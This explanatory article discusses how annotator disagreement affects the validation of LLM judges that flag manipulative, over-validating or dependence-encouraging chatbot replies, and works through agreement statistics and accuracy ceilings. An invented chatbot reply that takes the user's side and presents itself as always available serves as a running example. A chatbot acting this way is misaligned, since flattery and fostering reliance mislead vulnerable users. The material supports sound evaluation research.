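# Human disagreement about manipulation and excessive validation, and the limits it sets on judge accuracy

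## What annotators are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

In research on chatbots, a judge is a language model that labels or scores another language model's replies. Developers and researchers use judges to look for replies that manipulate a user, validate too much or encourage dependence, mostly because people cannot read conversations as fast as chatbots produce them. A judge's reported accuracy usually means its agreement with labels from human annotators (or raters), who may be lay people or experts with clinical training. Annotators often disagree with one another about these labels, which affects what the judge's reported accuracy can mean.

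In an invented exchange, a user writes that her sister has not answered since yesterday and is cutting her out. The chatbot replies, "It makes sense that this hurts. She's being unfair to you. Whatever happens, I'll always be here."

One careful reader finds the reply supportive because it acknowledges the user's distress first and uses the word "unfair", as a friend might. Another reader objects to that word. A day's silence is weak evidence that the sister is cutting the user out, since she may be working nights or have lost her phone, and the reply takes the user's side without the sister's account. A reader who works with lonely patients may pass over both sentences and worry about the last one, which presents the chatbot as the one who stays, right after a complaint about a relative who did not. All three understood the text correctly but made different assumptions about what it leaves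 out.

### What each label requires a rater to infer

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though studies define it more precisely in different ways. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation, requires influence that is strategic, covert and aimed at goals the manipulator already had. A rater who applies this definition to the sister reply has to decide what goal the chatbot had, which the transcript doesn't record. The taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has the same problem because it separates a stated intent, such as helping, from a hidden one, such as selling something or retaining the user. A rater would read "I'll always be here" as comfort if she supposes an intent to help, and as a retention device if she supposes that the company wants longer sessions.

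Other definitions put more weight on the person's state of mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that compromises someone's reasoning, unlike rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and must survive the person's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and allows that AI-written content can have manipulative effects that nobody intended. Awareness is no easier to judge from a transcript than intent. Asking the user may not settle it either, because the most effective manipulation, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), works on people who do not fully realise how their judgement is changing.

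Excessive validation means affirming a user beyond what the situation or the evidence warrants. The validation can be emotional, treating the user's feelings as understandable ("it makes sense that this hurts"), or it can be endorsement, agreeing with the user's account of what happened, why it happened or who is to blame ("she's being unfair"). Researchers mostly study excessive validation as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or side with them. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy changes with the wording of a prompt, instructs its judge not to count empathy unless the reply also validates the user's framing or conclusion.

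That rule helps, but the rater still needs to know whether the framing is true, and she has only one side of a family quarrel. Calling the sister "unfair" is mild if she has ignored every message for a year, but wrong if she hasn't replied because she is on a plane. *SyPS* reports that in the cases where judge and human labels differed, appropriate emotional support was hard to separate from sycophantic affirmation. Whether two separate labels would help needs to be tested.

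Encouraged dependence is behaviour by a chatbot that draws the user into relying on it in place of other people or her own judgement. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defined dependence by what had become secondary to the chatbot, and not simply by how often someone used it. A single reply cannot show what has become secondary, and the evidence may not exist until later. The participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tended to express dependency after they had disclosed their problems and received support, and the researchers thought that caring replies might reinforce the reliance. A reply that helps the user at the time can therefore be part of a pattern that only a reader of the whole history would recognise.

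A benchmark can avoid the problem by labelling something visible in the text. *INTIMA* (2025), which covers companionship behaviour, has a label for replies that reinforce isolation by presenting the chatbot as superior to human company. Raters can check the text for such a comparison. The sister reply probably wouldn't get this label because it makes no comparison, though a strict rater might find one implied. However, the label doesn't show whether any user came to depend on the chatbot. Users' own reactions are a poor guide to that too, because they often experience companionship-reinforcing replies as pleasant, according to the *INTIMA* category description.

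The labels also overlap, and the overlap differs between studies. *CogManip* counts gaining trust through excessive catering and inducing dependence through coercion as forms of manipulation. A rater using that scheme could label the sister reply manipulative for the same feature that raters in another study would label over-validation. The labels in the two datasets could then differ even if raters read the text the same way.

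### Validating a judge against human labels

Researchers normally check a judge on a sample of replies before relying on it. They write instructions, have several annotators label each reply independently, and combine those labels into a reference label. They then run the judge on the same replies and measure how closely its labels match the reference labels. If the match looks good enough, they use it to label the rest. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) is a typical case. Three expert annotators labelled 140 pairs of posts and responses, with a chance-corrected agreement above 0.70 among themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the same instructions, and its agreement with the experts' majority label was above 0.75. The researchers took this as support for using it at scale.

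Studies differ most in how they set the reference label. A majority vote gives a 2–1 split and a 3–0 split the same label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, two annotators worked separately and then resolved their differences by discussion. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged three annotators' scores on 70 emotionally or ethically difficult dialogues. Its judge's rankings correlated with those averages at 0.652 for empathy but only 0.339 for ethical guidance, where 1 means identical rank order.

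Some studies also set contested replies aside. *SyPS* reports 86.4% agreement between judge and human labels after excluding cases the researchers had marked unclear. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the judge with each of two annotators and reports a separate comparison limited to replies where both annotators agreed. These calculations are legitimate, but excluding disputed replies makes the test easier. The results then provide little information about replies like the one to the sister, which are the most likely to be excluded.

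These checks matter because LLM judges are now widely used. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls them a default for evaluating everything from translation to dialogue. A large part of the reason is that human rating takes so many resources, which is why *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tried models as raters on 838 conversations. Companies also have a practical interest in the labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists emotional reliance on AI as one of three focus areas in a safety update.

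A modest error rate in the sample can become a large problem in use. Suppose a developer monitors a million replies, of which 1% are over-validating, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise 49,500 false alarms and at most 10,000 correct ones. If the developer trains a chatbot on the judge's scores, the judge's errors will also affect the chatbot's behaviour. Training will penalise comfort if the judge mistakes it for sycophancy, and the chatbot will go on taking sides if the judge misses endorsement.

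### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies to which two annotators give the same label. But annotators can match by chance. If two annotators both label nearly everything "fine", they will agree nearly all the time even if they choose the few replies they flag at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

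$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The denominator is the room left above chance, and kappa is the part of that room which the annotators filled. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

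Suppose two annotators check the same 100 replies for manipulation. Each flags six, but only one reply is flagged by both. They disagree on ten replies, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance, both would flag a reply with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both would pass it with probability 0.94 × 0.94, for a total chance agreement of $P_e = 0.887$. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The table compares this with an invented case that has the same raw agreement but in which half the replies are manipulative.

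| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators flag | 1 | 45 |
| Only the first flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 89 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call the pattern in the left-hand column the kappa paradox, and it also occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* includes a set of 60 eyes on which two examiners agreed 53 times, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 agreements were "yes". When the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and changed nothing else, kappa rose to 0.77. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator had used a single label throughout. If the second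 annotator never flags anything, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of replies the first annotator doesn't flag, so the numerator of kappa, which is the difference between them, is zero.

Gwet's AC1, in the last row of the table, computes chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports it for that reason and describes kappa as heavily deflated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives a similar warning about safety evaluation, where lopsided labels are common, and reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures.

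A low kappa on a rare behaviour can still reflect real disagreement. In the left-hand column, at least one annotator flagged eleven replies, and both flagged only one of them. As a summary of whether two people recognise manipulation in the same replies, 0.11 is fairer than 0.89, which mostly reflects the 89 replies that neither flagged. Kappa is also the fairer summary for a judge, since one that never flagged anything would match the first annotator on 94% of these replies but have a kappa of zero. Reporting all four counts is more useful than reporting any single coefficient, and it takes little space.

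### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators. For each reply, it takes the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averages that share over all replies, and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each label. With three annotators and a yes/no question, pairwise agreement is 100% for a unanimous reply and one third for a 2–1 split, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Average pairwise agreement of 80% therefore means that the annotators split on 30% of the replies.

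Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce, so 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. James recommends alpha for its flexibility. It accepts missing labels, any number of annotators, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Weighted kappa also counts small disagreements less than large ones, but it compares only two raters at a time. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, uses a quadratic version of weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two scores.

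Lopsided labels also affect alpha, and in a small study a few items can change it a lot. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 interactions against separate conditions for sycophancy. Pairwise agreement was 80.6% and alpha 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue, compared with 83.3% and 0.64 on whether the model had shifted towards the user. If the annotators answered yes or no, they split on 14 items for the first condition and 12 for the second. That two-item difference cannot account for most of the gap in alpha, which must come largely from more lopsided answers about the user's cue.

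Researchers' choices in calculating agreement can also greatly change the result. In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rate the empathy in each turn of online conversations and obtained an alpha of 0.274, averaged over conversations. After filtering the ratings by how far they deviated and computing alpha in a different way, they reported values above 0.7 for every aspect rated, including empathy.

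Annotators can score high on any of these coefficients without labelling the right thing. If they were told to flag every reply containing the word "always", they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would not measure dependence. James makes the general point that agreement establishes consistency but not validity, and also passes on a warning against treating agreement as a hard ceiling on a model's performance. Any such ceiling has to be calculated separately.

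### Intraclass correlation

For scores on a scale, such as empathy from 1 to 10, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the variance that comes from real differences between replies, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from rater error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate this with six measurements of spinal movement. The true variance is 9.6 and the error variance is 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43.

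ICC comes in ten forms by their count, and the most important choice is between the reliability of one rater and the reliability of an average over $k$ raters. Averaging cancels part of the error, so the second figure is normally higher. The two are linked by a standard formula:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

Deng and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.720 for empathy. This is the reliability of their three annotators' average rating, and it implies about 0.46 for a single annotator. Koo and Li's rule of thumb calls values between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate and values below 0.5 poor, so the same ratings have moderate reliability when averaged and poor reliability when taken from one annotator. The averaged figure suits their study because they compared the judge with the annotators' average. However, comparing it with a single-rater figure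 from another study would not show that their annotators agreed better.

Panel size can also distort comparisons within a single study. For open-ended answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench, Li and colleagues report a panel reliability of 0.899 for twelve people and 0.632 for six model judges. If six more models behaved like the first six, the formula would raise the models' figure to about 0.77, so roughly half of the reported gap may come from the number of raters. Studies also differ in how strictly they measure agreement. Deng and colleagues used a "consistency" form, which ignores a constant difference such as one rater always being two points harsher than the rest, whereas Li and colleagues used "absolute agreement", which counts that difference as disagreement.

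ICC also depends on how much the replies vary in quality. Suppose that rater error has a variance of 1. If the sample mixes warm, cold and reckless chatbots, so that true quality has a variance of 4, ICC is 4/5, or 0.80. If every reply comes from one well-behaved chatbot and true quality has a variance of only 0.5, ICC drops to 0.33 with the same rater error. Koo and Li list a lack of variability among the rated subjects as one reason for a low ICC. ICC rises when researchers pool unlike tasks. The model judges of Li and colleagues reached 0.944 across six benchmarks but 0.573 on the summarisation benchmark alone, and the team call this a "reliability illusion".

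### Why figures in different statistics do not belong in one list

Even two kappas may not be comparable if they are based on different label schemes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), two trained students labelled 800 replies for whether they endorsed the user's action. With four categories, the students agreed on 49% of replies, for a kappa of 0.31. With two categories, their kappas with the judge were 0.70 and 0.86. These figures don't show that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other, because most of the students' disagreements in the four-category scheme were between "implicit" and "neutral" endorsement.

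The verbal grades attached to these numbers also make them harder to compare, because the same value can get different grades on different metrics. A common convention calls a kappa of 0.72 "substantial", while Koo and Li would call an ICC of 0.72 "moderate". James notes that the kappa thresholds are not universally accepted and that scores are not always comparable across metrics.

A single study can rank near both the top and the bottom of a table of agreement scores if the table mixes different statistics. The clearest example comes from outside this field. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, paid 46 people to grade search results. Alpha for a single rater was 0.571, and the ICC for a panel's average grade was 0.802. The annotators agreed on which of two rankings they preferred 72.1% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. On a question that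 drew a "yes" 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

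## Does human disagreement limit how accurate a judge can be?

Researchers often treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach, but Boguslav and Cohen (2017) and a professional literature search service looked for evidence of this limit and found none. On this view, if two people give a reply the same label only 68% of the time, no judge can match people on more than 68% of replies, and a judge that reaches 68% cannot improve further. Boguslav and Cohen's paper, *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six published statements of the claim, some by prominent researchers. None of the papers that made the claim cited a source for it.

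The rate at which annotators agree with each other does not always limit how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose that every reply either is or isn't manipulative, and that two annotators each label 80% of replies correctly and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. A judge that was always right would agree with each annotator on 80% of replies, because they would differ only when the annotator made a mistake, whereas a mistake by either annotator can make the two annotators disagree.

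The gap is wider if the reference label is a majority vote. Three such annotators are all right on 51.2% of replies, and exactly two are right on another 38.4%. The majority label is therefore correct on 89.6% of replies, which is what the perfect judge would score.

A judge with a true accuracy of $a$ matches one of these annotators on a fraction $0.2 + 0.6a$ of the replies, which equals the 68% agreement between annotators when $a$ is 0.8. A judge that "reaches human agreement" here is therefore as accurate as one annotator and still wrong about a fifth of the replies. The same method can estimate a judge's true accuracy from its reported accuracy. Against the majority of three annotators, the judge's score is $0.104 + 0.792a$, so a reported accuracy of 80% would mean a true accuracy of about 88%. This correction only works if the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors,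 which is a strong assumption.

### Systems that scored above human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen also asked the search service for counterexamples. Six of about 100 papers passed a manual check, and these reported 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in trial recordings. For these systems, the median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836.

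The search was for papers with that result, so it shows that the result happens but not how often. Among the other systems in their data, the median score was 0.587, below the median human agreement of 0.765. Some of the comparisons may also be unfair. Most of the papers scored their systems with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found and doesn't correct for chance. If the human figure is a chance-corrected kappa, the comparison favors the system. Boguslav and Cohen answer that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark names in a long text. But chance agreement isn't close to zero for a yes/no question such as whether a witness is lying.

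Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems by running simulations and using the same statistic for people and model. In their first experiment, each item had a single number, which could stand for how strongly a reply flatters the user. Annotators were more likely to answer "yes" when the number was higher, and for items in the middle the chance was close to even. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels, and then all three labelled 100 new items. Averaged over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, whereas an annotator sometimes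 gave the less likely one.

A second experiment varied how far the annotators' thresholds differed, how consistently they labelled, whether the model lacked an input that they used, and whether the model's labels were noisy. The model fell below human agreement in only a few of the 54 combinations. In each of those, it lacked an input, and in all but one, its labels were also noisy. In the exception, the annotators were very consistent and shared a threshold, which left little random error for the model to avoid. Differences in threshold increased the model's lead over human agreement, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

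These simulations don't show that a particular language model will exceed human agreement. The simulated model learned from the same annotators whose labels it then had to match. A judge that works from written instructions has had no such training, so its answers may not match the annotators' most common label. It may also see less than the annotators did. A judge that reads only the latest reply cannot use earlier turns, which would matter a lot for encouraged dependence. Still, some judges do exceed human agreement in practice. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), the judge's kappa with a four-person majority was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of the people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found most models at 0.29 to 0.44 on tasks where people averaged 0.28 with each other.

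### The ceiling against a randomly chosen annotator

To find the real ceiling, one has to start from how people divide on each reply. Imagine asking everyone in some population of annotators about reply $i$, and let $p_i(y)$ be the share who choose label $y$. If a judge also chooses $y$, it will match a randomly drawn annotator with probability $p_i(y)$. Its best choice is therefore the most popular label, and averaging over all $N$ replies gives the ceiling:

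$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_y p_i(y)$$

Two randomly drawn annotators both choose label $y$ with probability $p_i(y)^2$, so their agreement is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_y p_i(y)^2$$

$A$ can never be larger than $C$. Each square is a share multiplied by itself. Replacing one of the two factors in each square with the largest share cannot lower the total. The remaining factors add up to 1, so the new total equals the largest share. Agreement between people is therefore a lower limit on the best possible judge's score. This argument holds regardless of which label is correct, or whether any is.

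Suppose that annotators split 9 to 1 on half of the replies and 6 to 4 on the other half. Pairs of annotators agree on 82% of the first half and 52% of the second, or 67% overall. The best possible judge matches a random annotator on 90% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| | Every annotator is right on 80% of replies | Half the replies split 9–1, half 6–4 |
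|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 67% |
| Best judge against one annotator | 80% | 75% |
| Best judge against a majority of three | 89.6% | 81.0% |
| Best judge against a majority of nine | 98.0% | 86.6% |

Agreement between people is almost the same in both columns, but the ceilings differ by up to 11 points, so pairwise agreement alone does not determine the ceiling. With two labels, the ceiling $C$ must lie between the pairwise agreement $A$ and $\left(1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}\right)/2$. If agreement is 67%, the ceiling can range from 67%, when people are unanimous on 34% of the replies and evenly divided on the rest, to 79%, when they split 79 to 21 on every reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* reported pairwise agreement of 80.6% on whether the user had given a cue. Assuming yes/no answers, the ceiling for a judge scored against one such annotator would be between 81% and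 89%.

The common claim is true only at the bottom of the range. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) describes annotators who all agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Under this model, kappa estimates the share of easy items. With a kappa of 0.8 and two equally common labels, 80% of the items are easy, two annotators agree on 90% of all items, and no judge can be expected to match either annotator on more than 90%.

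Under their model, dropping disputed replies, as some validation studies do, still leaves arbitrary labels in the test set. If two annotators label 200 of 1,000 items by coin toss, they will agree on about 100 of those by chance. About 11% of the 900 agreed labels are then arbitrary, and the share could be as high as 13.8% at the 95% confidence level that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use. With that much noise, two equally good algorithms could differ by as many as 35 "correct" answers through chance. Requiring three annotators to agree cuts the expected number of chance agreements from 100 to 50, and the arbitrary share to about 6%.

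### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

The formula for $C$ needs the true shares, but researchers often have only three labels per reply. Using the observed shares instead (100% for a unanimous reply, 67% for a 2–1 split) overestimates the ceiling. If a reply truly divides people 60 to 40, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the observed share of the top label will average 76%. In the case with 9–1 and 6–4 splits, the estimated ceiling would average 83.5%, but the true ceiling is 75%. With a single label per reply, every reply would look unanimous and the estimate would be 100%.

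*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much this matters for emotion labels. The main dataset was GoEmotions, in which an average of 3.4 people labelled the emotions in each text. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the shortcut gives an unavoidable error of 0.258, or a ceiling of 74%. An estimator that corrects for small samples gives 0.391, or a ceiling of 61%. A representative classifier had an error of 0.388, so its accuracy is 13 points below the first ceiling but about equal to the second.

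Some of the disagreement may also come from careless labelling rather than ambiguous text. When Inoshita used a statistical model to remove that part, the shortcut's estimate fell to 0.197. Inoshita's only firm claim about GoEmotions is therefore that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. For offensiveness and irony labels, the most conservative estimates of unavoidable error are both about 0.14, compared with classifier errors of 0.332 and 0.388 respectively.

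Entropy offers another route to a ceiling. It measures, in bits, how evenly people's labels spread over the options. Fano's inequality connects the entropy $H_i$ of the labels on reply $i$ with the error rate $e_i$ of any judge that gives that reply one label:

$$H_i \le h(e_i) + e_i \log_2(K-1)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $e$. Suppose 60% of people choose one label for a reply, 30% choose a second and 10% choose a third. The entropy is 1.30 bits, so the inequality requires an error of at least 0.36, but the exact minimum is 0.40 because 40% of people chose a label other than the most common one. The Fano bound is never tighter than the exact figure, so Inoshita uses the exact figure as the main ceiling and reports the Fano bound next to it. When there are two possible labels, the bound equals the exact figure.

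Estimating the ceiling and scoring the classifier on the same labels is also a mistake, because the ceiling then reflects random variation in those labels. Inoshita split each text's annotators into two groups, estimated the ceiling from one group's labels and scored the classifier against the other's. If a classifier still scored clearly above the ceiling, Inoshita's rule was to suspect a bad estimate or leaked test labels rather than claim superhuman performance.

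Even a well-estimated ceiling applies only to the annotator population, instructions, labels and context used to estimate it. In the invented exchange about the sister, annotators might split 6 to 4 on whether "she's being unfair" is excessive validation. If they could read the past year of messages between the sisters, they might split 9 to 1, and the ceiling for that reply would rise from 60% to 90% for a judge that could also read those messages.

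### Ceilings for scores on a scale

For ratings such as empathy from 1 to 10, the ceiling is normally a correlation. Classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, treats a rating $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error that has nothing to do with $T$. The rating's reliability, which an ICC estimates, is $\rho = \text{Var}(T)/\text{Var}(X)$. If a judge reported $T$ exactly, its correlation with the ratings would be

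$$\text{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{SD}(T)\,\text{SD}(X)} = \frac{\text{SD}(T)}{\text{SD}(X)} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Two raters correlate with each other only at $\rho$, because both ratings contain error. A perfect judge correlates with a single rater at $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is larger than $\rho$ when $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, so the judge again agrees with people more closely than they agree with one another. Psychologists use the term "attenuation" for the loss of correlation caused by measurement error.

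Averaging several raters raises the limit. Combining the square root with the earlier formula for the ICC of an average, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the limit for $k$ raters:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If one rater's reliability is 0.20, a judge's scores can correlate with that rater's scores at about 0.45 at most. Averaging three raters' scores raises the reliability to 0.43 and the limit to 0.65. With ten raters, the limit is 0.85.

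In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had an estimated reliability of only 0.138. The highest correlation a classifier could reach with the ratings was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. For the ratings the study actually had, the limit was 0.737, and its classifier reached 0.262. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 to correct for the unreliable ratings gives a correlation of about 0.355. The raters disagreed a great deal, but their disagreement explains only a small part of the classifier's low score.

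The limit is even lower for a judge whose scores change from run to run or with small changes in the prompt. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this limit by multiplying the human and model reliabilities, then taking the square root. In the example with three raters, a judge with a reliability of 0.80 could reach at most 0.59 instead of 0.65.

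Researchers still set these limits too high or too low. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes the correlation between two independent panels of raters as the highest a noiseless model could expect to reach. That correlation is the reliability of a panel's average, and the limit for a noiseless model is its square root, as *SCRIBE* (2026) explains. If two panels correlate at 0.64, a noiseless model can reach 0.80.

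The opposite error is to treat a single human rater's performance as the limit. For the fluency ratings in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the consensus of 80 raters was so reliable that a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99. A single trained rater reached only about 0.62, so a model that scored 0.75 would outperform a typical rater and still be well below the limit. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses "upper bound" to mean the agreement between individual raters and the combined rating, which is why one of its LLM judges could exceed that bound, scoring 0.78 against 0.65 for the raters on ratings of recipes.

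All of these formulas assume that rating errors are independent and average out to zero. Leniency violates this assumption, because a strict rater errs in the same direction on every reply. Its effect on the limit depends on whether the same people rate every reply. In the example with a reliability of 0.20, suppose one fifth of the variance comes from real differences between replies, one fifth from leniency and three fifths from other errors. If different people rate different replies, leniency adds noise and the limit with three raters is 0.65. If the same three people rate everything, their leniency shifts every average by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the limit rises to 0.71.

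A correlation also can't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker who scores five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but if a score of 7 or higher counts as acceptable, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. They compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI replies to workplace tasks. The workers found 61.1% of the replies acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the configuration.

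Lyu and Thompson had only one worker rating per reply and estimated a reliability of 0.093 for averages by occupation, which would limit the correlation between judge and worker averages at that level to about 0.30. But random errors that average out to zero lower a correlation without shifting the average score. They therefore don't explain why the strictest judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored as much as 3.23 points below the workers on a nine-point scale.

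With yes/no labels, leniency has a different effect. Two annotators might rank a set of replies in the same order, from least to most over-validating, but one might flag the top 10% and the other the top 30%. They would then disagree on 20% of the replies. A judge that flagged the top 20% of the same ranking would agree with each annotator on 90% of the replies, although neither of them uses that cutoff.

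### When annotators make the same mistakes

More annotators help only if their errors are independent. Suppose every annotator mistakes the same 10% of replies, which are warm but harmful, for supportive ones. On the other 90%, each annotator is independently right four times out of five, as before. The table compares a judge that is always right with one that shares the annotators' mistake on the 10% and is right about the rest.

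| Reference label | Judge that is always right | Judge that copies the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Majority of three | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Majority of nine | 88.2% | 98.2% |

The worse judge scores ten points higher in every row, and adding annotators would not change that. The shared mistake also makes the labels look more reliable, because it raises agreement between pairs of annotators from 68% to 71%. If the mistake affected more than about 11% of the replies, the judge that is always right would agree with annotators less often than they agree with each other. A developer who trusted the common claim would then discard the better judge for falling short of human agreement.

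Bavaresco and colleagues note that people and judges in their study may appear to agree simply because similar biases affect them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report Reidsma and Carletta's finding that a classifier's measured accuracy can be too high when it overuses the same category as the annotators, and is often too low when the annotators make random errors. A judge's low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of errors the annotators made.

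In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) tried to work out how accurate people and models are when no answer key exists. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, so they agree at least as often as both are right. If one annotator being right makes it no less likely that the other is, then both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over pairs shows that the annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. Annotators who agree on 68% of replies can therefore be right on at most 82.5% on average, which fits the 80% in the first example. The proof also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, which makes the limit looser for a small panel. Xu and colleagues offer the version without those pairs, used here, as an approximation.

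They derive a minimum for the model's true accuracy, which is its agreement with the combined human label. This minimum holds if, whenever the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the same wrong one. If the minimum is above the limit for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

They checked their assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where the correct answer was simply the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. On the harder task, naming the most common shape, the weaker of two models was right on 57.9% of the pictures that people got wrong. They then applied the method to a standard test in which people and models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The limit for the average annotator was about 0.88, or 0.90 in the strict version, and the best model's rate of agreement with the human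 majority was 0.919. On sentiment labels with five classes, the best model reached 0.591, below the limit of 0.660, so the method could not show that the model outperformed people.

Shared mistakes loosen the limit for people without invalidating it, but they do invalidate the minimum for the model. The judge in the table that copies the annotators' mistake matches a majority of nine on 98.2% of replies, so the method would put its true accuracy at 98.2% or higher, when it is actually 90%.

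Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of labels known to be correct, to check that the assumptions hold. This is easy with coloured shapes. It may be possible for some kinds of manipulation, since researchers who instruct a chatbot to pursue a hidden goal know the intention that annotators have to guess. It is much harder for excessive validation, because there is often no agreed answer to how much comfort a situation warrants.

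### When no correct label exists

Some disagreement isn't error. Two people may understand the reply about the sister equally well and have the same information, but one thinks a friend may take sides and the other thinks a chatbot never should. If 60% of annotators hold the first view and 40% the second, a judge can still predict a random annotator's label at most 60% of the time. But it no longer makes sense to treat the annotators' labels as approximations of a perfect judge's answers.

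When annotators disagree on principle, adding more of them gives a misleading impression of certainty. On replies that divide people 60 to 40, the best possible judge can match the majority of nine annotators about 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel would be a better guide to the truth if annotators were making random errors, but here it only identifies the more common view more reliably, and 40% of people still reject the judge's label. Averaged scores have the same problem. If half of the raters give a reply 2 out of 10 for appropriate support and the other half give it 8, the average of 5 may be very stable even though no rater gave that score.

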